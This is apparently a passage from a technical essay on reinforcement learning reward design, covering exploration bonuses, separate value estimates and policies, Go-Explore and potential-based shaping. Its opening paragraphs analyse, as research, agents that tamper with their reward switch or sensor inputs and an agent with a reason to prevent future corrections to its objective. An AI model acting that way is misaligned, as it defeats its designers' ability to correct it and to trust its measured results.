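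Everitt and colleagues propose judging every plan by the agent's current reward function. The plan with the switch then scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the honest plan scores 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. To do this, the agent must predict the results of its plans and score them with its current reward function. An agent without a world model, trained directly on the rewards it receives, would still get 4 for using the switch, and training would reinforce that choice if the agent ever tried it.

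An agent that judges plans by today's reward function has a reason to prevent future corrections to it. For example, if the designer intends to change the objective from diamonds to rocks tomorrow, the agent would stop delivering diamonds, which today's function rewards. In Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams, an agent can gain by influencing something only if a causal path leads from its action through that thing to its reward. When today's function scores every plan, tomorrow's function can affect the score only through the agent's own later actions. If the agent plans as though it will keep following today's function, that path disappears, and it has no reason either to prevent the change or to bring it about. However, its behaviour may then be inconsistent, because it may start carrying a diamond today and abandon it halfway tomorrow.

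An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function can still tamper with the function's inputs. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, the agent can score as well by holding a picture of a diamond in front of the lens as by getting a real one. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that an agent should instead compute reward from its model of the world. An agent that had put up the picture would then know that no diamond was there. This approach depends on an accurate world model, which is another reason not to train that model to raise reward.

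This remedy is not enough for an agent that is still learning its objective. Suppose the child on the grid gets 10 for whichever career is right and 0 for the other, and both are equally likely. If it judges plans by its current reward estimate, which is 5 for either career, going straight for the money scores 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the mother first scores only 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. It therefore never asks, and its true return averages 4.9, although asking and following her answer would bring 9.5. To have a reason to ask, it must treat the right career as an unknown fact that her answer would reveal.

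## Why one number for three jobs fails in linked ways

A bonus of 0.5 for asking would have sent the child on the grid to its mother, because 4.5 + 0.5 is more than 4.9. But if every later question earned the same bonus, the child could eventually collect more by asking forever than by taking up either career, so the bonus that fixed its exploration would also spoil its objective.

Each of the reward's three jobs needs something different from the signal, and some of these needs conflict. When one number does all three jobs, changing it to suit one also changes it for the others. A fault in one job can then cause faults in another. In such a coupled failure, the designer can't repair either fault alone.

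| | Prediction target | Exploration bonus | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Either, if the record is accurate | High where the agent knows little or does badly | High where the agent does well |
| Change over time | Stable average | Shrinks as the agent learns | Fixed |
| Scale | Steady, because rescaling makes old forecasts wrong | Large enough to outweigh familiar rewards | Any positive scale |
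| Horizon | One consistent rule for what the return includes | Often continues past the end of an episode | Usually stops at the end of an episode |

Whether these needs conflict depends on the environment. In DeepSea, unfamiliar squares lead to the goal, so the bonus and the task reward favour the same moves until the agent first reaches it. On a 14-row grid, Schäfer and colleagues found that an actor-critic agent averaged 0 without a bonus and 0.94 with a count-based one, out of a possible 0.99.

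They also built an environment called Hallway, where the agent must walk right to a goal and then stay there to keep earning task reward. Walking on into the empty cells beyond the goal earns more bonus. With 10 cells before the goal and 10 after it, the same bonus, with a weight of 1, raised the average return from 0.49 to 0.85. With 30 and 30, it lowered the return from 0.42 to −0.06. The cells beyond the goal can't fully explain the harm, because the bonus also hurt in a 30-cell hallway that ended at the goal.

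### The songbird

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines designing a songbird's brain. A built-in circuit grades each song, and the bird learns from reward. For the song to improve, the reward should rise with the grade. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs practice. For that decision, the reward for practising should fall as the grade rises.

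Suppose grades run from 0 to 1 and looking for food gives a reward of 0.5. If the reward for practice equals the grade, a beginner whose singing is graded 0.2 looks for food instead and never improves, while an expert graded 0.9 practises all day. If the reward is 1 minus the grade, the beginner gets 0.8 and practises, but every wrong note now increases its reward.

Byrnes considers several ways to keep a single signal. Rewarding improvement, which solved Schmidhuber's problem with static, fails here if the bird learns slowly. The bird would choose 0.5 for food over a gain of 0.01 per session, even when it should keep practising for months. Rewarding the bird for wanting to sing well would require it to have that thought and its genes to specify which thought to reward. His solution is to send separate signals to two parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward when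 the song sounds good, and the part that schedules practice gets more when it sounds bad. Byrnes says this solution also evolved, citing Fee and Goldberg's 2011 work on songbirds.

A bird that could foresee the benefits of practice wouldn't need the second signal. Reward for good singing would be enough to make it practise, just as an ideal agent explores without a bonus. The songbird's conflict therefore applies to learners that can't plan that far ahead, including every practical agent on a hard enough task.

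### Left or right

All three jobs appear in a simple choice that an agent makes over and over. Going left gives a task reward of 1 every time, and the agent knows this so well that it gets no bonus. Going right gives a task reward of 0, plus a bonus of $\lambda/\sqrt{N}$ on the $N$th visit. An agent that compares the current payments goes right while

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt N} > 1, \quad\text{that is, while}\quad N < \lambda^2$$

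A large prize may appear on the right, but only on the 20th visit. To reach it, the agent needs a $\lambda$ above $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. If there is no prize, the agent wastes 20 visits with the same weight.

| Bonus weight λ | Visits to the right if it is empty | Task reward lost | Would find a prize on visit 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | No |
| 4.5 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
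| 10 | 99 | 99 | Yes |

Before the 20th visit, nothing the agent sees tells it which case it is in. So no weight is right for both.

The bonus also makes the critic mispredict task value. If the right is empty, its task value is 0, but a critic that has learned the mixed reward perfectly would predict 4.5 on the first visit, 2.25 on the fourth and about 1 on the 20th. A real critic also lags behind the falling reward. Suppose its estimate starts at the first reward, 4.5, and then moves a tenth of the way towards each new one, and the agent goes wherever the estimate is higher. The estimate for the right falls below 1 only after 36 visits, so the lag adds 16 wasted visits to the 20 the agent would make with a perfect critic.

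Raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the wasted exploration, cutting the total to 22. But if the task reward varied at random, the larger step would also make the forecasts noisier, with about six times the variance.

If the designer stops training after 17 visits to the right, the agent also fails at its task. Its estimate for going right is still 2.0, compared with 1 for going left, so the finished agent goes right forever and earns nothing. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, observed this kind of failure on a grid with a cliff beside the route to the goal. After 30 episodes, they removed the bonus and froze the agents' estimates. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards then performed far worse, because their estimates still included the old bonuses.

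In a second task, a taxi had to deliver a passenger for a reward of 1, and exploration stopped once the agent had passed five tests in a row. Afterwards, agents trained on the sum of reward and bonus averaged −33, though results varied enormously between runs, while agents that kept separate estimates of the two averaged 0.08. Both experiments were severe because the bonus, which was 0 for a new action and −1 for every repeat, never faded. On the cliff grid, the agents also had no chance to unlearn it.

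When a bonus doesn't fade, more training may not help either. If the right shows random digits, whose prediction-error bonus stays at 0.25, a weight of 4.5 raises the bonus to 1.125 per visit, and the agent always prefers the right to the left. Chen and colleagues built a small environment with a similar trap. The goal was at the top of the map, and each episode placed dots at new random positions along the bottom corridor. Agents trained on the mixed reward kept being drawn to the dots and did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

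### Game over

The horizon conflict doesn't appear in the left-right example, because each choice there is separate. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a video game player who tries a risky jump to reach a suspected secret room. If the jump fails, the game ends, but the player can start again and still find new places.

Suppose the jump succeeds one time in five and the room gives a bonus of 1, while other new places offer a further 0.5. If the return stops at game over, jumping is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the player should skip the jump and collect the 0.5. If the return continues into the next game, jumping is worth nearly 0.7, because failure only delays the 0.5. Continuing past game over would be dangerous for the task reward, because an agent could take a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

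Burda and colleagues found that agents trained only on the exploration bonus explored more rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* when the return continued past game over. With the game's own reward added, the advantage in rooms was smaller and the scores were about the same. Forecasting the stable task reward separately from the changing bonus did not help by itself, although they had expected it to. When both returns stopped at game over, a single forecast of the sum did slightly better than two separate ones, so a changing prediction target is a defect but does not always hurt performance much.

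Their treatment of scale shows more clearly how one repair can disturb another. They divided the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns, because the size of a prediction error varies greatly between games and during training. This helps the critic and makes $\lambda$ easier to choose. But exploration needs the bonus to fade, and the division works against that, as it does in BYOL-Explore.

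### Fixed mixtures on Atari games

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) paired the same learning agent with each of several bonuses and trained every version for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, then kept its settings for other games. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best and occasionally a random one.

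The bonuses clearly helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On the other five games that researchers consider hard to explore, they did no better than ε-greedy, which scored far higher than they did on *Gravitar*. On easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the score on all but one, while random network distillation and another prediction-error bonus roughly matched the baseline. The benchmark tested random network distillation without other techniques that had mattered to its performance in the original paper, so the results may understate that method.

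Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 games, with one weight that they had chosen to work well across games. They took one run with the mixed reward and one with the task reward alone, and asked how often the mixed reward scored higher, counting ties as half. The answer was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.52. On average, then, adding the bonus was about as good as a coin toss, but in some games it made an enormous difference in one direction or the other:

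| Game | Task reward only | Fixed mixture | Fixed mixture, task reward rescaled | Rescaled, with fading bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 |
| *Enduro* | 1,025 | 798 | 815 | 1,096 |
| *Battle Zone* | 83,826 | 47,128 | 72,117 | 61,939 |

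The last two columns help separate the causes. "Rescaled" means the program divided the task reward by a measure of its recent spread. In *James Bond*, this alone removed the loss, so the problem there was mostly scale. In *Star Gunner* and *Enduro*, rescaling made little difference, but letting the bonus fade raised the score above the score with the task reward alone. In *Battle Zone*, fading lowered the score. Each score is an average over a few runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

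*Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later compared methods on 57 Atari games and also found that random network distillation had a less than even chance of beating the same agent without a bonus. The paper suggests this might be because its networks lacked memory, but Chen and colleagues used networks with memory and found no overall gain either. The paper's own method adds randomly chosen rewards that change every episode. It did better across the 57 games but poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which still seems to need a bonus for novelty.

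Most of this evidence concerns one bonus and one family of games. It shows that a designer facing a new game can't assume a fixed mixture will help, but not that every fixed mixture fails. Results also depend on details of the program, and *RLeXplore* (2024) lists how the two rewards are optimised together among the factors that make results hard to reproduce. Weighted sums remain common, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that designers still typically fix the weight and tune it by hand.

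### Tuning the weight

Tuning $\lambda$ can remove the scale failure on a task that the designer can run many times. A good value is also partly predictable. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) found that larger weights worked better on tasks with rare rewards and smaller ones on a task with frequent rewards.

But the range of weights to search is wide. Chen and colleagues needed a weight of 388 in *Enduro* and 5 in *Venture* to make the bonus about as large as the task reward. Matching the sizes greatly improved the score in *James Bond* but reduced it in *Yars' Revenge*. When they tried five weights on each of six games, no ratio of bonus to task reward helped consistently.

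Tuning the weight can also do the exploring that the agent was supposed to do. Suppose the designer of the left-right agent tries weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first four runs make 0, 3, 8 and 15 visits to the right and find nothing. The fifth finds the prize, and the designer reports that $\lambda = 5$ works. Schäfer and colleagues make this objection to published results that show only the best settings and leave out the tuning needed to find them. The tuning can be worthwhile if the same weight then works on many similar tasks, but the weights that Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned on one hard game didn't carry over to the others.

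Even with the best constant weight, the prediction target still moves and the bonus still has the same horizon as the task reward. A songbird with one signal needs the reward for a bad song to be high for one decision and low for another, which no single weight can provide.

### Letting the bonus fade

Fading the weight addresses the bias in the final policy, which is the failure that tuning handles worst. If the weight falls to 0 and the agent keeps learning and trying both options for long enough, its estimates come to reflect only the task reward. This works even for a bonus that would never shrink by itself. In the random-digits example, if the weight starts at 4.5 and drops by 5% after each visit, the screen gives more reward than the left for only three visits.

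With the count-based bonus, however, the same schedule stops the agent after 8 visits, long before the prize. To reach visit 20, the agent would need a starting weight of about 11.9, so the first visit would give a bonus of 11.9 instead of 4.5, and the critic's early forecasts would be further from the task value. Using a bonus of $\lambda/N$, which fades faster than $\lambda/\sqrt N$, has a similar drawback, because $\lambda$ must be above 20.

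The rate of fading is therefore one more setting to tune. Schäfer and colleagues varied this rate by a factor of 10,000 for their count-based bonus. When the bonus faded too slowly, it disrupted training, and when it faded too fast, the agent barely explored. The Hallway results depended heavily on the rate. Most agents that learned to reach the goal there stepped back and forth beside it instead of staying.

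On the Atari games, fading the bonus improved on the fixed mixture overall. But a method that adjusts the weight during training by constrained optimisation had a 0.59 probability of scoring higher than fading. In most games, that method gradually shifted weight towards the task reward, as a fading schedule would. In *Carnival*, it shifted weight back towards the bonus late in training, and the score rose sharply.

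## Separate value estimates, policies and phases

A fading bonus still passes through the same critic and policy as the task reward. Designers can instead keep the two rewards separate, and the table lists three places to do this, from the smallest change to the largest.

| What the designer separates | Learns from the task reward alone | Learns from the bonus | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
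| Value estimates | One forecast of return | A second forecast of return | The policy, which maximises the weighted sum |
| Policies | The policy the designer keeps | A second policy, which gathers the data | The data |
| Phases | A policy trained after exploration ends | An explorer that runs first | The data, or a world model learned from it |

### Two forecasts for one policy

Because a return is a sum, the return from a mixed reward equals the task return plus $\lambda$ times the bonus return. A critic can therefore forecast the two separately and add them:

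$$V(s) = V_E(s) + \lambda V_I(s)$$

Burda and colleagues gave their critic two output heads on a shared network. One predicts the game's own reward until the game ends, and the other predicts the bonus, with a return that continues into the next game. The policy trains on the sum of the two.

The heads can also have different discount factors. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.999, but less than 1% with 0.99. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, raising the discount factor for the task reward improved performance, while raising it for the bonus hurt exploration. Raising the bonus's discount factor did help when the agent trained on the bonus alone. The best two-headed agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

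Splitting the value estimate doesn't by itself change what the agent does. In the left-right example, with a bonus weight of 4.5, the estimate for going right was 2.0 after 17 visits. Two heads would estimate 0 for the task reward and 2.0 for the bonus, so the agent would still go right. But a designer who stops training then can drop the bonus estimate, and the finished agent goes left.

The split also lets the designer use a step size of 0.5 for the bonus, so that its estimate falls quickly, and keep 0.1 for the task reward, so that its forecasts stay steady.

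Morere and Ramos apply the bonus weight only when the agent chooses an action. Experimenters can then stop exploration when a budget runs out, restart it if the agent has settled on a poor solution, or see how the agent would act if it only explored.

### A family of mixtures

*Never Give Up* (2020) describes an agent for Atari games whose exploration bonus partly resets in every episode, so the bonus never vanishes. Such a bonus can't easily be removed from a value function that includes it. The agent therefore learns many value functions with different bonus weights, using a single network that takes the weight as an extra input.

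Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, report that this network could be unstable and fail to learn even in simple environments, especially when the two rewards differed in size and in how often they arrived. Their own agent, Agent57, has a separate network for each reward:

$$Q(s,a,j) = Q_E(s,a,j) + \beta_j\, Q_I(s,a,j)$$

Here $j$ indexes 32 pairs, each consisting of a bonus weight $\beta_j$ and a discount factor. The discount factors range from 0.99 for the most exploratory pairs to 0.9999 for the least exploratory.

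Both networks train on the same recorded play and estimate returns for the same policy, which picks the action with the highest sum of their two estimates. Badia and colleagues prove that, under simple gradient descent, this is equivalent to training a single value function on the summed reward. The split therefore leaves the objective unchanged but lets each network adapt to the size and noise of its own reward. Removing the split reduced the agent's performance by more than 20%.

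*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, says the main reason for the split is to keep the gradients of the two value estimates from interfering. But sharing a network can also help. *When should agents explore?* (2021) adds a bonus head to a shared network and warns that the head may act as an auxiliary task. An agent with the extra head might therefore do better even if its exploration were no better.

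Before each episode, a small learning program in Agent57 selects one of the 32 pairs and evaluates that choice only by the total game score. The task objective thus selects the mixture, as fitness did in Singh and colleagues' search over reward functions, but Agent57 searches within a single training run.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 Atari games. MuZero had beaten it in 51, and R2D2, on which Never Give Up was built, in 52. Never Give Up played *Surround* about as well as a random policy, although R2D2 got the best possible score in that game. Agent57's record can't be attributed to the split alone, because Badia and colleagues also added the selection program and trained on longer stretches of play.

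### When the task reward blocks exploration

Separate forecasts can also help a designer find out why an agent isn't learning. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives the critic one output for each part of the reward. Each output trains on its own part, and the policy trains on the weighted sum of the outputs.

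One measure of the influence of a part of the reward is how much the policy's next update would change without it. A part can have a large predicted value but little influence. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 10 for staying upright, whether it steps or stands still, and 1 more for stepping. Only the extra 1 affects its choice.

In one test by MacGlashan and colleagues, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross obstacles. It received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so the penalty dominated early training and the robot tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues then started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. The robot made more progress early on and learned faster. They could change the weight without disturbing the predictions because each output predicts its own part of the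 reward before weighting.

A designer who saw only the robot's low score might have added an exploration bonus, even though the problem was in the task reward. Holding back the full penalty at first only saved time, because robots trained with it from the start also learned good policies eventually.

The extra forecasts make learning harder. Across eight simulated control tasks, the simplest version of the method did clearly worse than an ordinary critic. It matched the critic only after the researchers changed how it computes targets and combines conflicting gradients.

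### A forecast for a policy the agent doesn't follow

MacGlashan and colleagues warn that each forecast describes only the current policy. The designer can't use it to predict what a policy retrained with different weights would achieve, which limits the problems that separate value estimates can fix.

Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 or open a door. Behind the door, it can take a reward of 2 or watch a screen that gives a weighted bonus of 3. An agent that maximises the sum opens the door and watches the screen, so its task forecast for opening the door is 0. If the designer switches off the bonus, the agent takes the reward of 1, although it could get 2 behind the door.

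To value the door at 2, the agent needs a forecast for a policy that pursues only the task reward. It can learn that forecast from the explorer's experience if the explorer has taken the 2 at least once. Agent57 nearly has such a forecast, because its family of policies includes some with a bonus weight near 0.

However, forecasts for different policies can't be added together to get the total reward of a single policy. The best task policy gets 2 behind the door and the best exploration policy gets 3, but no policy gets 5. In an earlier method, each forecast assumed the best policy for one part of the reward. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this method doesn't converge to the best overall policy.

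### A second policy for the task

Decoupled RL, the method of Schäfer and colleagues, trains two complete policies:

1. The explorer acts in the environment and trains on the task reward plus the weighted bonus.
2. The program records each step with its task reward and leaves out the bonus.
3. At regular intervals, the task policy trains on these records.
4. The designer tests the task policy and keeps it.

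The bonus can no longer bias the task policy's training objective, but it still determines which experiences are recorded. If the bonus leads to poor exploration, the task policy is trained on poor data.

The records show what happened when the explorer chose the actions, and the task policy would choose differently. The actor-critic version corrects for this with importance weights:

$$\rho(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a\mid s)}$$

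Suppose the explorer goes right 80% of the time and left 20%, while the task policy would go right 10% of the time and left 90%. Each recorded step to the right then has a weight of 0.125, and each step to the left 4.5. Out of 100 recorded steps, the 80 to the right count as 10 and the 20 to the left count as 90, which matches the task policy.

If the explorer went left only once in 100 steps, that one record would have a weight of 90, and one lucky or unlucky outcome could greatly change the update. Q-learning avoids these weights because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the explorer did. Schäfer and colleagues also tested a version based on Q-learning.

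The first tests varied the bonus weight from 0.01 to 100. On a 10-row DeepSea grid, the actor-critic and Q-learning versions came close to the best possible return at almost every weight, while agents trained on the mixed reward were more sensitive, especially to large weights. In the Hallway with 10 cells before the goal and 10 after it, no method learned much at very large or very small weights, and the actor-critic version was only slightly more robust. In tests that varied how fast the bonus faded, the actor-critic version was again among the most robust. A third version, built on PPO, was more sensitive to the fading rate than an ordinary actor-critic agent.

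The returns below are for count-based bonuses. They are averages over the whole of training, so slow learning lowers them.

| Task | No bonus | Mixed reward | Separate task policy, actor-critic | Separate task policy, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea, 20 rows | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea, 24 rows | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
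| Hallway, 20 cells and 20 beyond | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway, 30 cells and none beyond | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Hallway, 30 cells and 30 beyond | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

The separate actor-critic policy helped most in the long hallways, where the mixed reward hurt performance, but in the longest, an agent without any bonus still did better. On the DeepSea grids, where the bonus and the task reward favour the same moves, the separate policy did worse than an agent trained on the mixed reward. The mixed reward caused fewer problems there, and learning from another policy's data has its own drawbacks. Schäfer and colleagues report that in some of the harder tasks, the separate policies reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best agents with a mixed reward.

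### When the two policies drift apart

The task policy's returns sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and some of these drops coincided with unstable importance weights. Clipping the weights gave similar results. Schäfer and colleagues attribute the problem to distribution shift, meaning that the task policy learns from situations and actions unlike those it would encounter and choose itself. Their importance weights correct for the explorer's choice of action in each square, but not for how often it visits the square.

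The problem grew when the explorer was trained on the bonus alone. On the 10-row DeepSea grid, the task policy still solved the task, although the explorer never achieved high returns. In the Hallway with 20 cells on each side, the task policy appeared to train less well. An explorer that earns nothing for staying at the goal is unlikely to learn to stay there, and the task policy needs examples of staying.

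Penalizing differences between the two policies kept them close and made returns steadier in both tasks. But it also separates their roles less, because an exploration policy that must resemble the task policy can explore less freely.

Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) independently developed a different compromise in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. According to Schäfer and colleagues, the explorer in this method trains only on a count-based bonus and the task policy uses a form of Q-learning, but the agent acts on a combination of the two. The task policy therefore helps gather its own data, which should reduce the mismatch. The method also aims to let the explorer adapt quickly as the bonus changes. Schäfer and colleagues keep the two policies fully separate, and found that the actor-critic versions of their own method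 reached higher returns in several tasks and depended less on the settings.

### A poor result on Atari

Chen and colleagues included a decoupled agent in their comparison on Atari games. One summary covers the 30 games in which the plain mixture had beaten the task reward alone. They rescaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the task reward alone gets 1.

| Method | Mean | Median |
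|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 384.57 | 1.22 |
| Fixed mixture, task reward rescaled | 427.08 | 1.05 |
| Decoupled agent | 1.54 | 1.00 |

Almost all the difference between the means comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.2 points there and the plain mixture averaged 2,280, so the mixture's rescaled score for that game is roughly 11,000. Averaged over 30 games, that score contributes about 380 to the mean of 384.57. The decoupled agent scored 0 in that game.

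The medians are much closer. The decoupled agent used the rescaled task reward, so the second row, with a gap of 0.05, is the fairer comparison. Choosing games that the plain mixture had won also favours the plain mixture. Across all games, each of the two had the higher average score in about half.

Unlike the main version of Decoupled RL, the tested agent always penalises the explorer for differing from the task policy. Schäfer and colleagues tried this penalty only as an addition. It could prevent exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Until the agent finds a reward, the task policy has nothing to learn from and stays close to its aimless starting behaviour, and the penalty keeps the explorer close to that behaviour too. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the comparison has no version without the penalty. The penalty does not always prevent exploration, since the decoupled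 agent averaged 1,439 points in *Venture*, another hard game, which was more than the plain mixture.

The result is still evidence against separate policies as a general remedy. When both were compared with an agent trained on the task reward alone, the decoupled agent did no better than the rescaled mixture. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping the two policies similar is not enough, and they attribute their own method's better results to its constraint on the task return.

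### The same test without neural networks

In large agents, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the separation or from errors in the neural networks. In a bachelor's thesis, *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Intrinsic Motivation Methods*, Rezan (2025) replaced the networks with two tables that each store a value for every state and action. One table guides exploration, while the other learns only from the task reward, using both real steps and steps simulated with a learned model.

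Rezan tested the design in three mazes, in DeepSea and in a simplified Hallway. Two of the mazes change during training. In one, the agent's usual passage closes and another opens. In the other, a shortcut appears while the old route still works, so an agent that has stopped exploring never finds it. An agent with separate tables can keep looking for shortcuts without adding the bonus to its task table.

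Rezan reports that agents with two tables consistently found better policies, learned more steadily and depended less on the bonus weight than an agent with one. This suggests that separation can help even without neural networks. However, the main experiments paid a bonus for actions the agent hadn't tried recently, and such a bonus never fades permanently. The single-table agent's estimates therefore still included the bonus during testing. Part of the advantage is probably the one Morere and Ramos had already measured, and a mixed reward whose bonus faded would be a stronger baseline. The environments are also small and deterministic, so the tests provide little evidence about distribution shift in large networks.

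### Exploring before the task is known

Exploration can also finish before anyone specifies a task. Burda and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the bonus alone, and the agents consistently found more than half of the first level's rooms. They collected keys because opening doors led to new rooms. In the best setting, four of the five runs scored 6,700 at some point. But their scores were not consistently high, because an agent trained this way has no incentive to repeat a successful move once it is familiar. Anyone who wants a reliable player still has to train one afterwards.

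In 2020, Jin and colleagues proved a guarantee for this approach, which they called reward-free exploration. Their algorithm takes each state in turn, treats reaching it as the goal, and learns a policy for getting there. It then uses all these policies to record what every action does in every state. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, since they can add very little to any return. When the designer later supplies a reward function, the algorithm plans from the recorded data without interacting with the environment again.

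With high probability, the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, for any number of reward functions. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes this takes is at most about

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2} \times \text{a power of } H$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode, leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many episodes.

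The number of episodes an agent needs grows with $S$ if it knows its reward in advance, and with $S^2$ if it doesn't. With 100 states, not knowing the task can therefore require up to about 100 times as many episodes, and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this extra factor in the worst case. An agent with a known reward needs to learn only how good the next state will be on average after each action, whereas an agent that must be ready for any reward needs to learn the probability of each possible next state.

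The guarantee applies to environments small enough to list every state. Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues also published in 2020, applies the same division to simulated robots that receive only camera images. During the first phase, the agent learns a world model and trains its explorer inside it, using disagreement among several networks' predictions as the bonus. Because the explorer trains in the model, it can head for places where it expects disagreement instead of first having to come across them.

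In the second phase, the designer supplies a reward for the recorded experience. The agent learns to predict that reward and trains a task policy entirely inside the world model. Sekar and colleagues found that these policies performed almost as well as those of an agent that had received the task reward from the start. Both phases depend on the world model, so any detail it leaves out is unavailable for every later task.

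An explorer that doesn't know the task also has to spread its effort. Suppose it makes 1,000 visits to a building with 100 rooms, or 10 visits per room. If the task turns out to involve only five rooms, an explorer that knew this could have visited each one 200 times, making the errors in its estimates about 4.5 times smaller. This loss of accuracy may be acceptable when the designer expects many different tasks, because the agent explores only once.

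### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the phases without a bonus. It addresses two weaknesses of agents that follow a bonus. An agent may explore half of one corridor, switch to a second and later find no bonus left at the entrance of the first, so it has no incentive to return to the part it never saw. An agent that takes random actions on the way back may also fail to arrive. If 5% of its actions are random, it completes a 100-step route without a random action only 0.6% of the time.

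In the first phase, the program shrinks each game screen to a tiny greyscale picture and treats screens with the same picture as one place. In each round, it picks a place from its archive, favouring rarely visited ones, and returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game. It then takes random actions and adds any new places to the archive, along with the routes to them. If it reaches a known place with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route.

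A saved route works only if the game repeats exactly, so in its second phase Go-Explore trains a policy that can cope with random disturbances. Training starts near the end of a successful route and moves the starting point back as the policy succeeds. The policy learns from the game's own reward, so novelty influences where the program searches but is never part of a reward. Without any game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost four times the previous best.

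The first phase depends partly on the task, because the program uses the score to choose which routes to keep in the archive. It also depends on how the program groups screens. If a key is too small to appear in the shrunken picture, a room with the key and the same room without it count as one place. Restoring a saved copy is possible in a game but not with a physical robot. In a 2021 version, Ecoffet and colleagues instead trained a policy to return to the chosen place. This removes the need for saved copies, but the agent has to learn to return before it can explore further.

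## Adding a bonus without changing which policy is best

An agent with separate policies has to learn from data that suits one policy better than the other, and an agent with separate phases has to train twice. A designer can avoid both problems by leaving the bonus in the reward and making sure it doesn't change which policy is best. One way is to choose a bonus that cancels out over time. Another is to require the agent to get as much task reward as it could have without the bonus.

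### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, though the story is sometimes told as if it circled the goal. On each lap, the agent earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

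Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to remove the incentive to circle. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi$, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose three states A, B and C form a loop and have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, with no discounting. The table compares this bonus with one that rewards only increases in potential, as in the bicycle example, and one that equals the potential of the state reached.

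| Move | Change in potential | Increases only | Potential itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C to A | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole loop | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If the bonus is the potential itself, an agent can collect the potential of 2 or 3 again on every lap. The same error keeps an agent at an instrumental goal when its reward includes that goal's value.

### Why the changes cancel

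Over $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends, the potentials are bounded, and $\gamma$ is below 1, then the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to 0 as $N$ grows. The bonus then changes every policy's return from $s_0$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The gaps between policies don't change, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

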